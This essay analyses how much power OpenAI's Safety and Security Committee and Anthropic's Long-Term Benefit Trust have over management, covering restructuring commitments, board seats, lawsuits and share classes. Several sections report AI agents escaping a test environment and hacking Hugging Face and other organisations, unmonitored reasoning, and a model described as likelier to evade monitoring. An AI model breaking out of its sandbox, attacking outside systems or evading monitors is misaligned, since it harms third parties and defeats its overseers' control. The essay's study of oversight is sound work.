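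This removed the worst conflict of interest, since the chief executive no longer helped to oversee himself. It also put D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, on a committee with some power over Altman's products. But OpenAI has never published the document, dated the same month, that sets out the committee's exact powers.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring under which its charity would no longer control the business and would instead make grants for health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected, and in October 2025 they allowed a different version in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones.

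The SSC stays within the OpenAI Foundation, not the operating company, OpenAI Group. It oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk limits.

When OpenAI Group's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee can't be one of those directors, but he can attend their meetings and receives the same safety information. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other Foundation director also had to be off the company's board.

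The agreements give the committee's members some protection from investors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that OpenAI Group's stockholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They can't remove members of the Foundation's board, so a committee member who blocked a valuable model might lose a seat on the company's board but could stay on the committee.

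Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The attorneys general, however, can now enforce them. They can sue OpenAI for breaking a specific promise as well as for the vaguer offence of straying from a charitable purpose. Members of one of the Foundation's board committees must be available to meet the attorneys general twice a year, and senior executives every quarter.

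However, the commitments require only the chair to stay off the company's board, and in 2025 the other three members sat on both boards. A member who sits on both could approve a sales plan and then have to decide whether to delay the model it depends on.

The chair's right to information also has a weakness: he receives what the company's directors receive, so if managers don't tell them about a problem, he may not hear about it either. The Foundation's access to the company's employees would let him ask them, but he would need a reason to ask.

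The committee's most explicit power also concerns releases. It oversees development too, and its power to require "mitigation measures" could presumably cover stopping a dangerous test, but the published commitments don't specify this. That omission became important in the summer of 2026.

### Why "only the mission" doesn't mean "only safety"

The mission is for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity, so even directors who consider only the mission must weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. If a new model were slightly more dangerous than the last one but much better at medical research, they would have to consider how many people it would help and what those people would lose if its release were delayed.

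The attorneys general required the company to pursue its mission according to the OpenAI Charter, a public statement of its principles. The Charter covers broadly distributed benefits and technical leadership as well as long-term safety. A director could therefore argue that a delay would harm the mission by causing OpenAI to lose its technical lead.

In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said it had changed its structure to pursue its mission amid intense competition from companies seeking private gain. Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki have written that a safer future is one in which power over AI is widely spread (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). On that view, a broad release makes the world safer, so even a director who cared only about safety might vote for it.

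Money could also influence the decision, even though directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation is itself a large stockholder and spends its money on charity, so a director could describe a rise in the share price as more money for curing diseases. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 1% rise would be worth about $2 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant that rewards a steep rise in the share price. This gives it another reason to prefer speed, and Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the SSC.

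The mission can also require more caution than a safety-only mandate would. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. An overseer who could only approve or reject OpenAI's models would have no reason to consider that. But the mission gives an overseer little guidance, because she can use it to support releasing a model, delaying it or withdrawing from competition. Her choice will depend on her own judgment and on what managers tell her about the likely benefits.

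The attorneys general had a reason to accept such a broad purpose. Their job is to hold a charity to its existing purpose, and a safety-only mandate would have replaced OpenAI's with a narrower one.

### Two delays and a "grantmaking organization"

The best evidence of how the SSC behaves is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. Many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had delayed a model. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

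This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever managers propose. The delays caused by its questions may be the more encouraging part. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a board that knows less than the manager follows his recommendations, so he has the real authority. A committee that won't finish its review without more data resists this, because managers have to inform it before it agrees.

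But outsiders can't tell from Kolter's testimony which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. A formal request could have meant waiting two days for a missing test result, or delaying a model for two months and losing customers. Managers may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because the delays did them little harm.

It also took a lawsuit to make this much public. In late 2025 Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Some secrecy is justified, since explaining why a model is dangerous might help someone misuse it. But OpenAI could publish the number and length of the delays without revealing such details.

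Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that does research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

Taylor was describing the body that makes the final decision on whether OpenAI's models are safe enough to release, although the question was about research, which a charity's board isn't expected to do itself. If he sees safety as the company's job and grants as the Foundation's, he may not think the SSC needs investigators. As chair of both boards, he probably has considerable influence over whether it gets them.

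### The September 2026 review

In September 2026 two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, published a review of OpenAI's compliance through their joint project, Not For Private Gain. They judged that OpenAI had met five of the 20 commitments they examined and presumed that it had met eight more, usually because they saw no sign of a breach. They called three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most directors be independent. They found the other four partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

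The authors aren't neutral. They campaigned against the restructuring, and OpenAI subpoenaed one of them, Nathan Calvin of Encode, at his home while defending itself against Musk. They also worked from public information, so some of their doubts are about how little OpenAI discloses. But they found Kolter's testimony encouraging, and they accept that the company's board is mostly independent on a narrow definition, because Altman is the only manager on it.

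They object that a majority of the directors have other ties to OpenAI's business. For example, the two who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. These ties matter even if neither director is on the SSC, because the committee belongs to the Foundation's board and would need that board's support in a serious dispute with management.

The most damaging finding is that the SSC has no known oversight staff. Calvin told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire people. Ten months later, he and his co-authors had seen the Foundation hire for grants and general operations but not for overseeing the company, even though the agreements require the company to give the Foundation people and resources at no cost.

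The Foundation could afford to hire investigators. Twenty of them at $1 million each a year would cost $20 million, about 2% of the $1 billion or more it planned to spend over a year. Tyler Whitmer, another author of the review, told 80,000 Hours, in *OpenAI*, that leaving the work to four volunteer directors would be a "big failure mode", although he thought the four might be quite a good team.

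The committee has no staff of its own, so it has to rely on safety teams that managers can reorganise whenever they like. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI moved the assessment of biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the models. OpenAI had already disbanded another safety team in February, and its head of safety systems announced his departure in July.

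The August change can reasonably be defended because it lets the people who assess a risk work beside the engineers who understand it, and because a separate risk team's warnings can go unheeded. But if the assessors report to managers who want to release the model, a part-time committee has a greater need for someone to check the assessors' work.

OpenAI Group must also publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI hadn't issued it when the September review came out, and it isn't clear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to explain how often the SSC had used its powers, what staff it had and how it learned of safety incidents. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by giving those facts.

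### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed computer environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. By then, the SSC had existed for two years and had held its stronger legal position for nine months.

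The September review pieced together what OpenAI's staff knew from the company's own disclosures and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| May | A team noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages, but didn't understand why it mattered |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
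| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which staff then patched |
| 7 July | Staff resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| Mid-July | Agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and OpenAI didn't realise |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without OpenAI having identified its own agents as the cause |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning hadn't been running on these tests. One employee said related incidents had been happening for a while. So the company had about two months of warnings, but the people who received them either missed their significance or thought the tests could continue.

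OpenAI has said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack. Nobody outside the company knows what the committee did before the attack. Its members may have heard about the earlier incidents and accepted management's view of them, asked for safeguards that didn't work, or heard nothing until July.

The last possibility seems the most likely, though the evidence for it is indirect. Staff who didn't think the activity in June justified stopping a test would have had little reason to report it to a committee of part-time directors. Managers and staff at any large company filter problems this way before they reach the board. The Boeing case shows the danger of letting managers do all the filtering. A safety committee can reduce that danger by deciding in advance which kinds of incident it must hear about. OpenAI hasn't said whether the SSC had made such a rule.

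The attack also exposed gaps in the 2025 agreements. One of the models involved was unreleased, and the power to halt releases does not prevent harm during testing. The mission-only rule binds directors, but employees decided how to supervise the tests and when to resume them. The directors may never have had a decision to make.

The written rules that the SSC oversees were also out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding when a model is safe, calls for a review at least once a year, but by September 2026 OpenAI hadn't updated it for 17 months. The framework didn't mention that the SSC belonged to the Foundation or that the committee could require safeguards. With one or two full-time staff, the committee would probably have noticed that the framework was out of date.

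None of this proves that a different kind of overseer would have prevented the attack. Models made by Anthropic and Meta, which have very different boards, also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain acknowledges this but describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano explained why he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, he counts as the second Foundation director required to be off that board. OpenAI therefore appears to have met this requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

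Managers don't seem to have chosen Christiano for his leniency. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were subjective guesses. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" and said its governance was stronger with people who would challenge prevailing assumptions.

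If the other members haven't changed, the SSC now has five members, and three of them also sit on the company's board, so Christiano's appointment didn't give a majority to those who sit only on the Foundation's board. He and Kolter could be outvoted by the three who also have to consider revenue as company directors. Those three won't necessarily side with management, since the mission-only rule applies to them at the company too, and D'Angelo has opposed Altman before.

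Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models. He has agreed to recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This stops him from using his public office to favour the company, but the government loses his help with evaluations, one of the subjects he knows best. Because OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, an SSC member now also works for the government of which the Pentagon is part, an important customer, although he is in a different department.

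Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. An overseer with that view could hesitate to stop only OpenAI if she thought its rivals would carry on. But he believes developers can help by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC's decisions can't yet meet that standard because they are confidential.

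### The Astra decisions

Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, gave the SSC an obvious occasion to use its power. OpenAI paused some training and testing as the model's hacking abilities approached the critical level in its Preparedness Framework. The company was supposed to add safeguards for critical models to the framework before any model reached that level. According to the September review, it classed Astra as critical without having done so, though it had promised in August to update the framework.

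OpenAI had also acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor than earlier models and more likely to evade monitoring. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why the company had deployed such a model weeks after its agents had evaded safeguards to hack other firms.

The SSC could have halted the release, and evidently it didn't. OpenAI was adding isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access and more monitoring, and the committee may have asked for some of these measures or judged them sufficient. It may also have concluded that the benefits of Astra outweighed the remaining risk, as the mission allows. OpenAI hasn't explained which of these reasons, if any, applied.

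OpenAI did hold back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, presents this as an example of waiting when a model needs more time to meet safety standards. It describes a safety review before each stage of model development and says that frontier models now train without live internet access. It also says that the company's decisions "may be" reviewed with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC.

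That wording doesn't show whether the committee ordered the delay, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards. Kolter made his two formal requests before he testified in May, so neither can explain a decision made months later. Management may have held the model back because it expected the committee to object, in which case the committee influenced the decision without voting on anything. But the attack, the bad publicity and the investigations that followed also gave managers reasons to wait.

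A clearer test would be a model that managers badly wanted to release and the SSC refused. There is no public record of one.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

In October 2026 three researchers wrote to the SSC and two other bodies at OpenAI, a week after the company fired them. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

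In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press. They said they had believed their contacts with outside safety organisations were part of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still working out its rules on such contacts during the investigation. They warned that their sudden dismissal had left colleagues afraid to speak and unsure where the limits were. This is one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had reasons that the letter leaves out.

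The warning matters to the SSC regardless of who was right about the dismissals. A committee without investigators needs employees to tell it what managers have missed or played down. The 2023 board learned most of what it knew about Altman from two senior executives who chose to speak. If engineers now believe that raising a concern with the wrong person could get them fired, the committee will depend even more on official briefings.

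Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor and to set clear rules for working with outsiders. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements gave less access than Altman had pledged. It isn't known whether the SSC replied to the letter or looked into the dismissals.

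According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing the development of frontier AI, which is a more hopeful sign for the committee. In 2023 the staff's threat to leave defeated the board. If that many employees now want the company to be more careful, a decision to hold back a model might not provoke the same revolt, and some staff might even threaten to leave if the committee didn't act.

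### California goes to court

The attorneys general are the main outsiders who can make the SSC do its job. *Not For Private Gain* argues that they could intervene if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and sued on 16 November.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Group and the Foundation as defendants, so the state is suing the overseer along with the company it oversees. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The complaint also quotes a sentence that appears in Christiano's statement about losing control of AI, and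 attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees.

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI itself reported these incidents, and not all of them are cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes. If the figures are right, it would be useful to know how many of the more than 80 incidents the SSC had heard about.

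OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

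Bonta's two claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance, which any business could face. He didn't sue for a breach of the 2025 agreement or of the Foundation directors' duties. One likely reason is that, to show the SSC had put money before the mission, he would have to prove what its members knew and why they acted as they did. A nuisance claim may only require him to show that the testing endangered the public.

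He also seems to have had trouble getting information, despite the regular meetings the agreements provide for. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. This is an account from OpenAI's opponent, but if it is accurate, even a state official with subpoena power was struggling to learn what had happened inside the company.

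Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which would be a small sum for OpenAI unless a court counted a very large number of violations. An order to change how it tests models, or to give up profits, would matter more. The case might also make the SSC's own records public, as Musk's lawsuit revealed the two delays.

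## How much power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have over management?

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is to choose directors, so unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it can't halt the release of a model. If managers wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade their chosen directors to stop the release, or replace them with people who would.

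Anthropic changed the rules governing the trust just before it sold shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The new rules protect the trust better from outside investors, but they also help the seven co-founders resist the trust. Two of them are the chief executive and the president, whom the trust is supposed to help oversee.

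### What the trust's share can do

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and gave it a new class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect and remove some of the directors. The class now consists of a single share, held by the trust. The five trustees vote it as a unit, can't sell it and earn nothing from it, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Anthropic has four other classes of stock, each with a different mix of financial and voting rights.

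| Class | Main holders | What it votes on | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
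| T | The trust | Election and removal of the trust's directors | No |

Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes some major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous loops, gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model, and a change in who owns most of the shares. The warning presumably gives the trustees time to act through their directors. The trust can stop the company's decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to stop them. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

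### A purpose that includes profit

The trustees own no stock in Anthropic, but like the board they help to elect, they still have to weigh the stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit.

When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that AI could do huge harm to people who have no dealings with the company. Unlike customers and suppliers, the general public can't negotiate over price and terms. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial decisions and concentrate on extreme events, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market "above all other objectives".

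That example sets a low standard. Managers could meet it while putting a lot of weight on being first, as long as they gave some weight to other things. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the trust's rules, add that the founders think Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A trustee who shares this belief could approve a risky release because the company would otherwise lose its lead, and with it some influence over how the rest of the industry behaves.

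The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This seems right as a description of the mandate. But a safety-only mandate would be awkward for a body that chooses most of a company's directors. Directors handle financing, hiring and contracts as well as dangerous models, and trustees who could consider only safety would have no basis for judging whether a candidate could do the rest of the job.

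Only one of the Trust's five founding trustees, Paul Christiano, worked mainly on technical research into keeping AI under control. He left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The other four were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a group of charitable projects.

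### Three years to reach a majority

Anthropic's first funding agreements, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. Anthropic replaced the committee with the trust before the committee had elected anyone.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anthropic announces the trust and its five founding trustees |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves the trust |
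| April 2024 | Christiano leaves the trust |
| May 2024 | The trust elects its first director, Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joins the trust, and Reed Hastings joins the board |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joins the trust as Bahl and Robinson leave |
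| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board |
| April 2026 | The trust elects Vas Narasimhan, which gives it four of the seven directors |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns from the board |

Former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke has also become a trustee, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Shah now chairs the trust and is its only remaining founding trustee.

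The trust took three years to get a board majority mostly because Anthropic planned it that way. Under the 2023 rules, the trust could elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, and met that deadline. Anthropic said that a slow start would leave time to correct mistakes in an untried structure, and that young companies often work best when few people have a say in how they are run.

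Both reasons are sensible for an ordinary start-up, but Anthropic had also argued that AI might soon affect everyone. It spent those three years training much more powerful models while people other than the trustees elected most of its board. The trust was therefore weakest while the company was making its early choices about how to test models, whom to hire and how fast to grow.

The trustees were also slow to fill vacancies. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the trust for replacing neither Matheny nor Christiano and for leaving a board seat empty. The trust seems to have had only three members until Fontaine joined. Good trustees are hard to find, since they should understand AI but own no part of Anthropic, and the company took a year to find the first five. Even so, three trustees have less time than five to monitor a fast-growing company.

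The trust-elected majority lasted about a month. When Kreps resigned in May, probably because of a conflict of interest, the board had three directors the trust had elected and three others. The trustees had the power to fill his seat but had not done so by 7 October, according to loops. So for at least four months, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the casting vote if the board tied, as long as he had no conflict of interest in the matter.

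Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. Authorized members include empty seats, so the trust can have a majority of the seats while its directors have only half the votes.

### Has the trust opposed management?

Anthropic gave the trustees at least two obvious reasons to object in 2026. In February it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have before developing more dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests.

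The earlier policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees should have had a chance to argue against the rewrite. It's unclear what they advised. They might have agreed with management that Anthropic shouldn't pause while its competitors carried on. A trustee whose purpose includes stockholders' interests could defend that position.

The trustees also lacked the votes to insist. The trust had elected at most three directors before April, and in July it had three of the six directors in office. Its directors would not have been a majority on either occasion, even if all of them had sided with the trustees against management. The trustees could have protested publicly or threatened to resign, but neither is a power under the trust's rules.

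In June, law professor Jesse Fried called the trust untested, and the accounts of it published during the week of the listing describe no clash with management. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because trustees and managers would both have reason to settle a disagreement privately.

The best-known case of restraint at Anthropic involved no disagreement between the trust and the founders. In April 2026 the company limited access to its Claude Mythos model after tests showed it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with extra safeguards. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the delay was easier because the trust and the founders were aligned, but that this was "at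 a moment when they felt they were leading the pack".

Gadinis's account doesn't show that the trustees changed anyone's mind. If the founders already wanted to hold Mythos back, the trust only had to agree with them. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance is ambiguous evidence of the trust's power for the same reason. The refusal hurt the company, since the government then designated it a supply chain risk, but it was management that refused. The trust would face a harder test if a competitor was ahead and the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was unsafe.

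### Three seats, and a fourth that needs consent

Most descriptions of the trust give it four of the seven board seats. Under the prospectus, however, according to Head Topics, the trust nominates one of these four directors but needs the agreement of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove her.

| Seats | Who chooses the director | Who else must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | The trust | Nobody |
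| 1 | The trust | The nominating committee |
| 3 | Stockholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | Nobody |

The founders are likely to control that committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, already sits on it under the controlled-company exemption, so management now has a say in one of the trust's choices.

Fried, who has studied Anthropic's structure, told The New York Times, in the article that The Irish Times republished, that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority, though he didn't think they fundamentally altered how the company is governed. The practical effect depends on the dispute. If the trustees want the board to delay a model and their directors are reluctant, the trustees can replace three of those directors without asking anyone. But three votes out of seven aren't enough to stop a release, and the fourth director keeps her seat unless a committee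 that includes management agrees to remove her.

She might well vote with the trustees anyway. The trust chose her, and if she is worried about a model, the president's role in approving her appointment won't change that. But the trustees can't guarantee her vote, and both sides know this before a dispute begins. The committee also has a reason to prefer candidates who are unlikely to side with the trustees in a serious dispute.

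Each side can block the other's choice for the fourth seat. The founders can't give it to an ally unless the trustees nominate him, so neither side can build a majority alone. If they can't agree, the seat may stay empty, leaving three directors from each side. A tied vote would preserve the status quo, so a motion to dismiss the chief executive would fail. A motion to approve a release would also fail, unless the chief executive still has the casting vote he had before the listing.

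Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when the company's commercial and safety interests conflict. Under these rules, the trustees can say no only if at least one director whom they can't freely replace supports them.

### The directors the trust elects

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board, and loops infers from the allocation of seats that it appointed Liddell too. This is a better starting point for overseeing management than OpenAI's first safety committee, which included the chief executive and five of his employees. Narasimhan also runs the drug company Novartis, so he has experience in an industry that must test its products for harm before selling them.

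But the committee's two members have very little time to follow everything Anthropic tests, and Narasimhan already has a full-time job. Neither is an AI researcher, so they will need help to judge a technical argument that a model is safe. The Standard's description of the committee doesn't mention a power to halt releases like the one OpenAI's committee has. The full board ordinarily gives a committee its authority, so if the two members objected to a release, they would probably need to persuade at least two more directors.

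The trustees can't own Anthropic stock, but the directors they elect can. Hastings, the lead independent director, has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price of $83. Before the offering, a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and Liddell proposed to buy about $3 million. Hastings can't take back the fund's money for himself, but any shares it bought would still give him a reason to care about the stock price.

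These are modest sums for rich people, and nothing suggests that either man would ignore a danger because of them. Still, it is odd that Anthropic took care to keep money from influencing the people who choose the directors, then allowed the directors, who make the decisions, to be paid partly in stock. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives a reason to worry about this.

### Who can dissolve the trust

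Anthropic's lawyers wanted to protect the trust without making it permanent. Under the 2023 rules, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained power and the company learned how well the trust worked. Anthropic called this provision a failsafe, while Fortune (2026) called it a "kill switch".

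NPR reports that, since the listing, dissolving the trust has required approval from all seven co-founders and a majority of the stockholders who have voting rights. Any one founder can therefore block dissolution, whatever the investors want. But if all the founders want to dissolve the trust, they need only an ordinary majority of the votes, instead of the supermajority that the old rules required.

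Mowshowitz wrote that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who criticised stakeholder governance with Lucian Bebchuk, similarly told NPR that they could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". The stock they own makes this plausible, but whether they could do it depends on which votes count.

If the founders' special share counts towards the stockholder majority, its 50.1% is enough for the seven founders to reach that majority alone. If only ordinary Class A shares count, they need the support of other stockholders. Each founder owned about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering, or roughly 22% for all seven, so they would need holders of about another 28% to join them.

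Employees could supply most or all of that. NPR puts their combined equity at about $232 billion. That would be around 2.8 billion shares, or 38% of the Class A stock, at the offering price, and closer to 28% at $111.50, the higher price at which the shares began trading. At either price, the founders and employees together would have a majority if all the employees' equity carried a vote. But some of it is probably options and stock that employees haven't yet received, which can't vote. Employees also hold the Class E shares, which may give them an additional say if changing the trust is one of the matters on which those shares vote.

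The founders might not need the employees' votes. If the trustees had just blocked a very profitable model, many outside investors would be glad to vote against them. The main obstacle to dissolving the trust, and probably the only serious one, is therefore that the founders would all have to agree.

This gives the trust more power when the founders disagree. If Dario Amodei wants to release a model that one co-founder thinks is too dangerous, the trustees can side with that co-founder without putting the trust at risk. If all seven founders wrongly believe the model is safe, the trust would be the last check inside the company, but that is also when the founders could most easily remove it.

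Fried argued that the old kill switch would discourage trustees from fighting investors. The same argument now applies to the founders, because a trustee who wants the trust to survive has to keep the support of at least one of them. She may therefore save her objections for the most serious cases, or settle for a small concession when she thinks the company should stop.

### Pressure from the share price

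The founders have a lot of money at stake in any such dispute. Each owned more than $20 billion of stock just after the listing. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each of them with over $4 billion. According to The Tech Portal, they must wait up to a year before selling more shares, so they would lose money if a decision lowered the share price in the meantime.

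Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and other infrastructure. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Managers could argue that holding back a model would endanger the company's ability to pay. The LTBT's trustees have to take this argument into account, whereas trustees with a safety-only mandate could ignore it unless it affected safety.

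The argument would be weaker for a short delay, because only about $70 billion of those commitments is due within twelve months. Anthropic could probably afford to hold back a model for an extra two or three months. A long pause, or several short ones in a row, would be harder to justify, and investors might start selling well before the money ran out.

NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned investors that, to serve its public benefit, it may delay or abandon opportunities even if this hurts stockholders in the near term. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe. Todd Underwood, who used to lead engineering teams there, told The New York Times that the company would choose safety over money. These statements may well be sincere, and a warning in a prospectus makes it harder for investors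 to complain later. But they describe managers' intentions, and overseers are there partly in case those intentions change.

### When the founders leave

The founders decide together how to use their special share. Each founder who is still active has one vote, according to Financial Express. If a majority can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary stockholders, so a split among the founders gives investors more say.

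Once most of the founders have gone, the special share disappears. Ordinary stockholders will then fill the three seats the founders now control, and the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer couldn't replace the whole board at a single meeting.

Long terms could also slow down the trust. Under Delaware law, stockholders can usually remove a director on a board like this only for misconduct or another serious cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The trust could therefore remove a director for becoming too friendly with management only if the charter kept its right to remove directors at will.

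Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The trust would at least face less resistance then, because no founder would sit on the nominating committee and no group would hold a built-in majority of the general votes. A later chief executive would probably have less support among the staff than a founder would.

But the founders could stay for decades, and the decisions the trust was meant for may come sooner. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves itself. According to NPR, the research organisation METR concluded in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their previous rate, mostly because the company uses AI tools in its own research. If the most dangerous models arrive within a few years, the trust will have to deal with them while the founders are still in charge.

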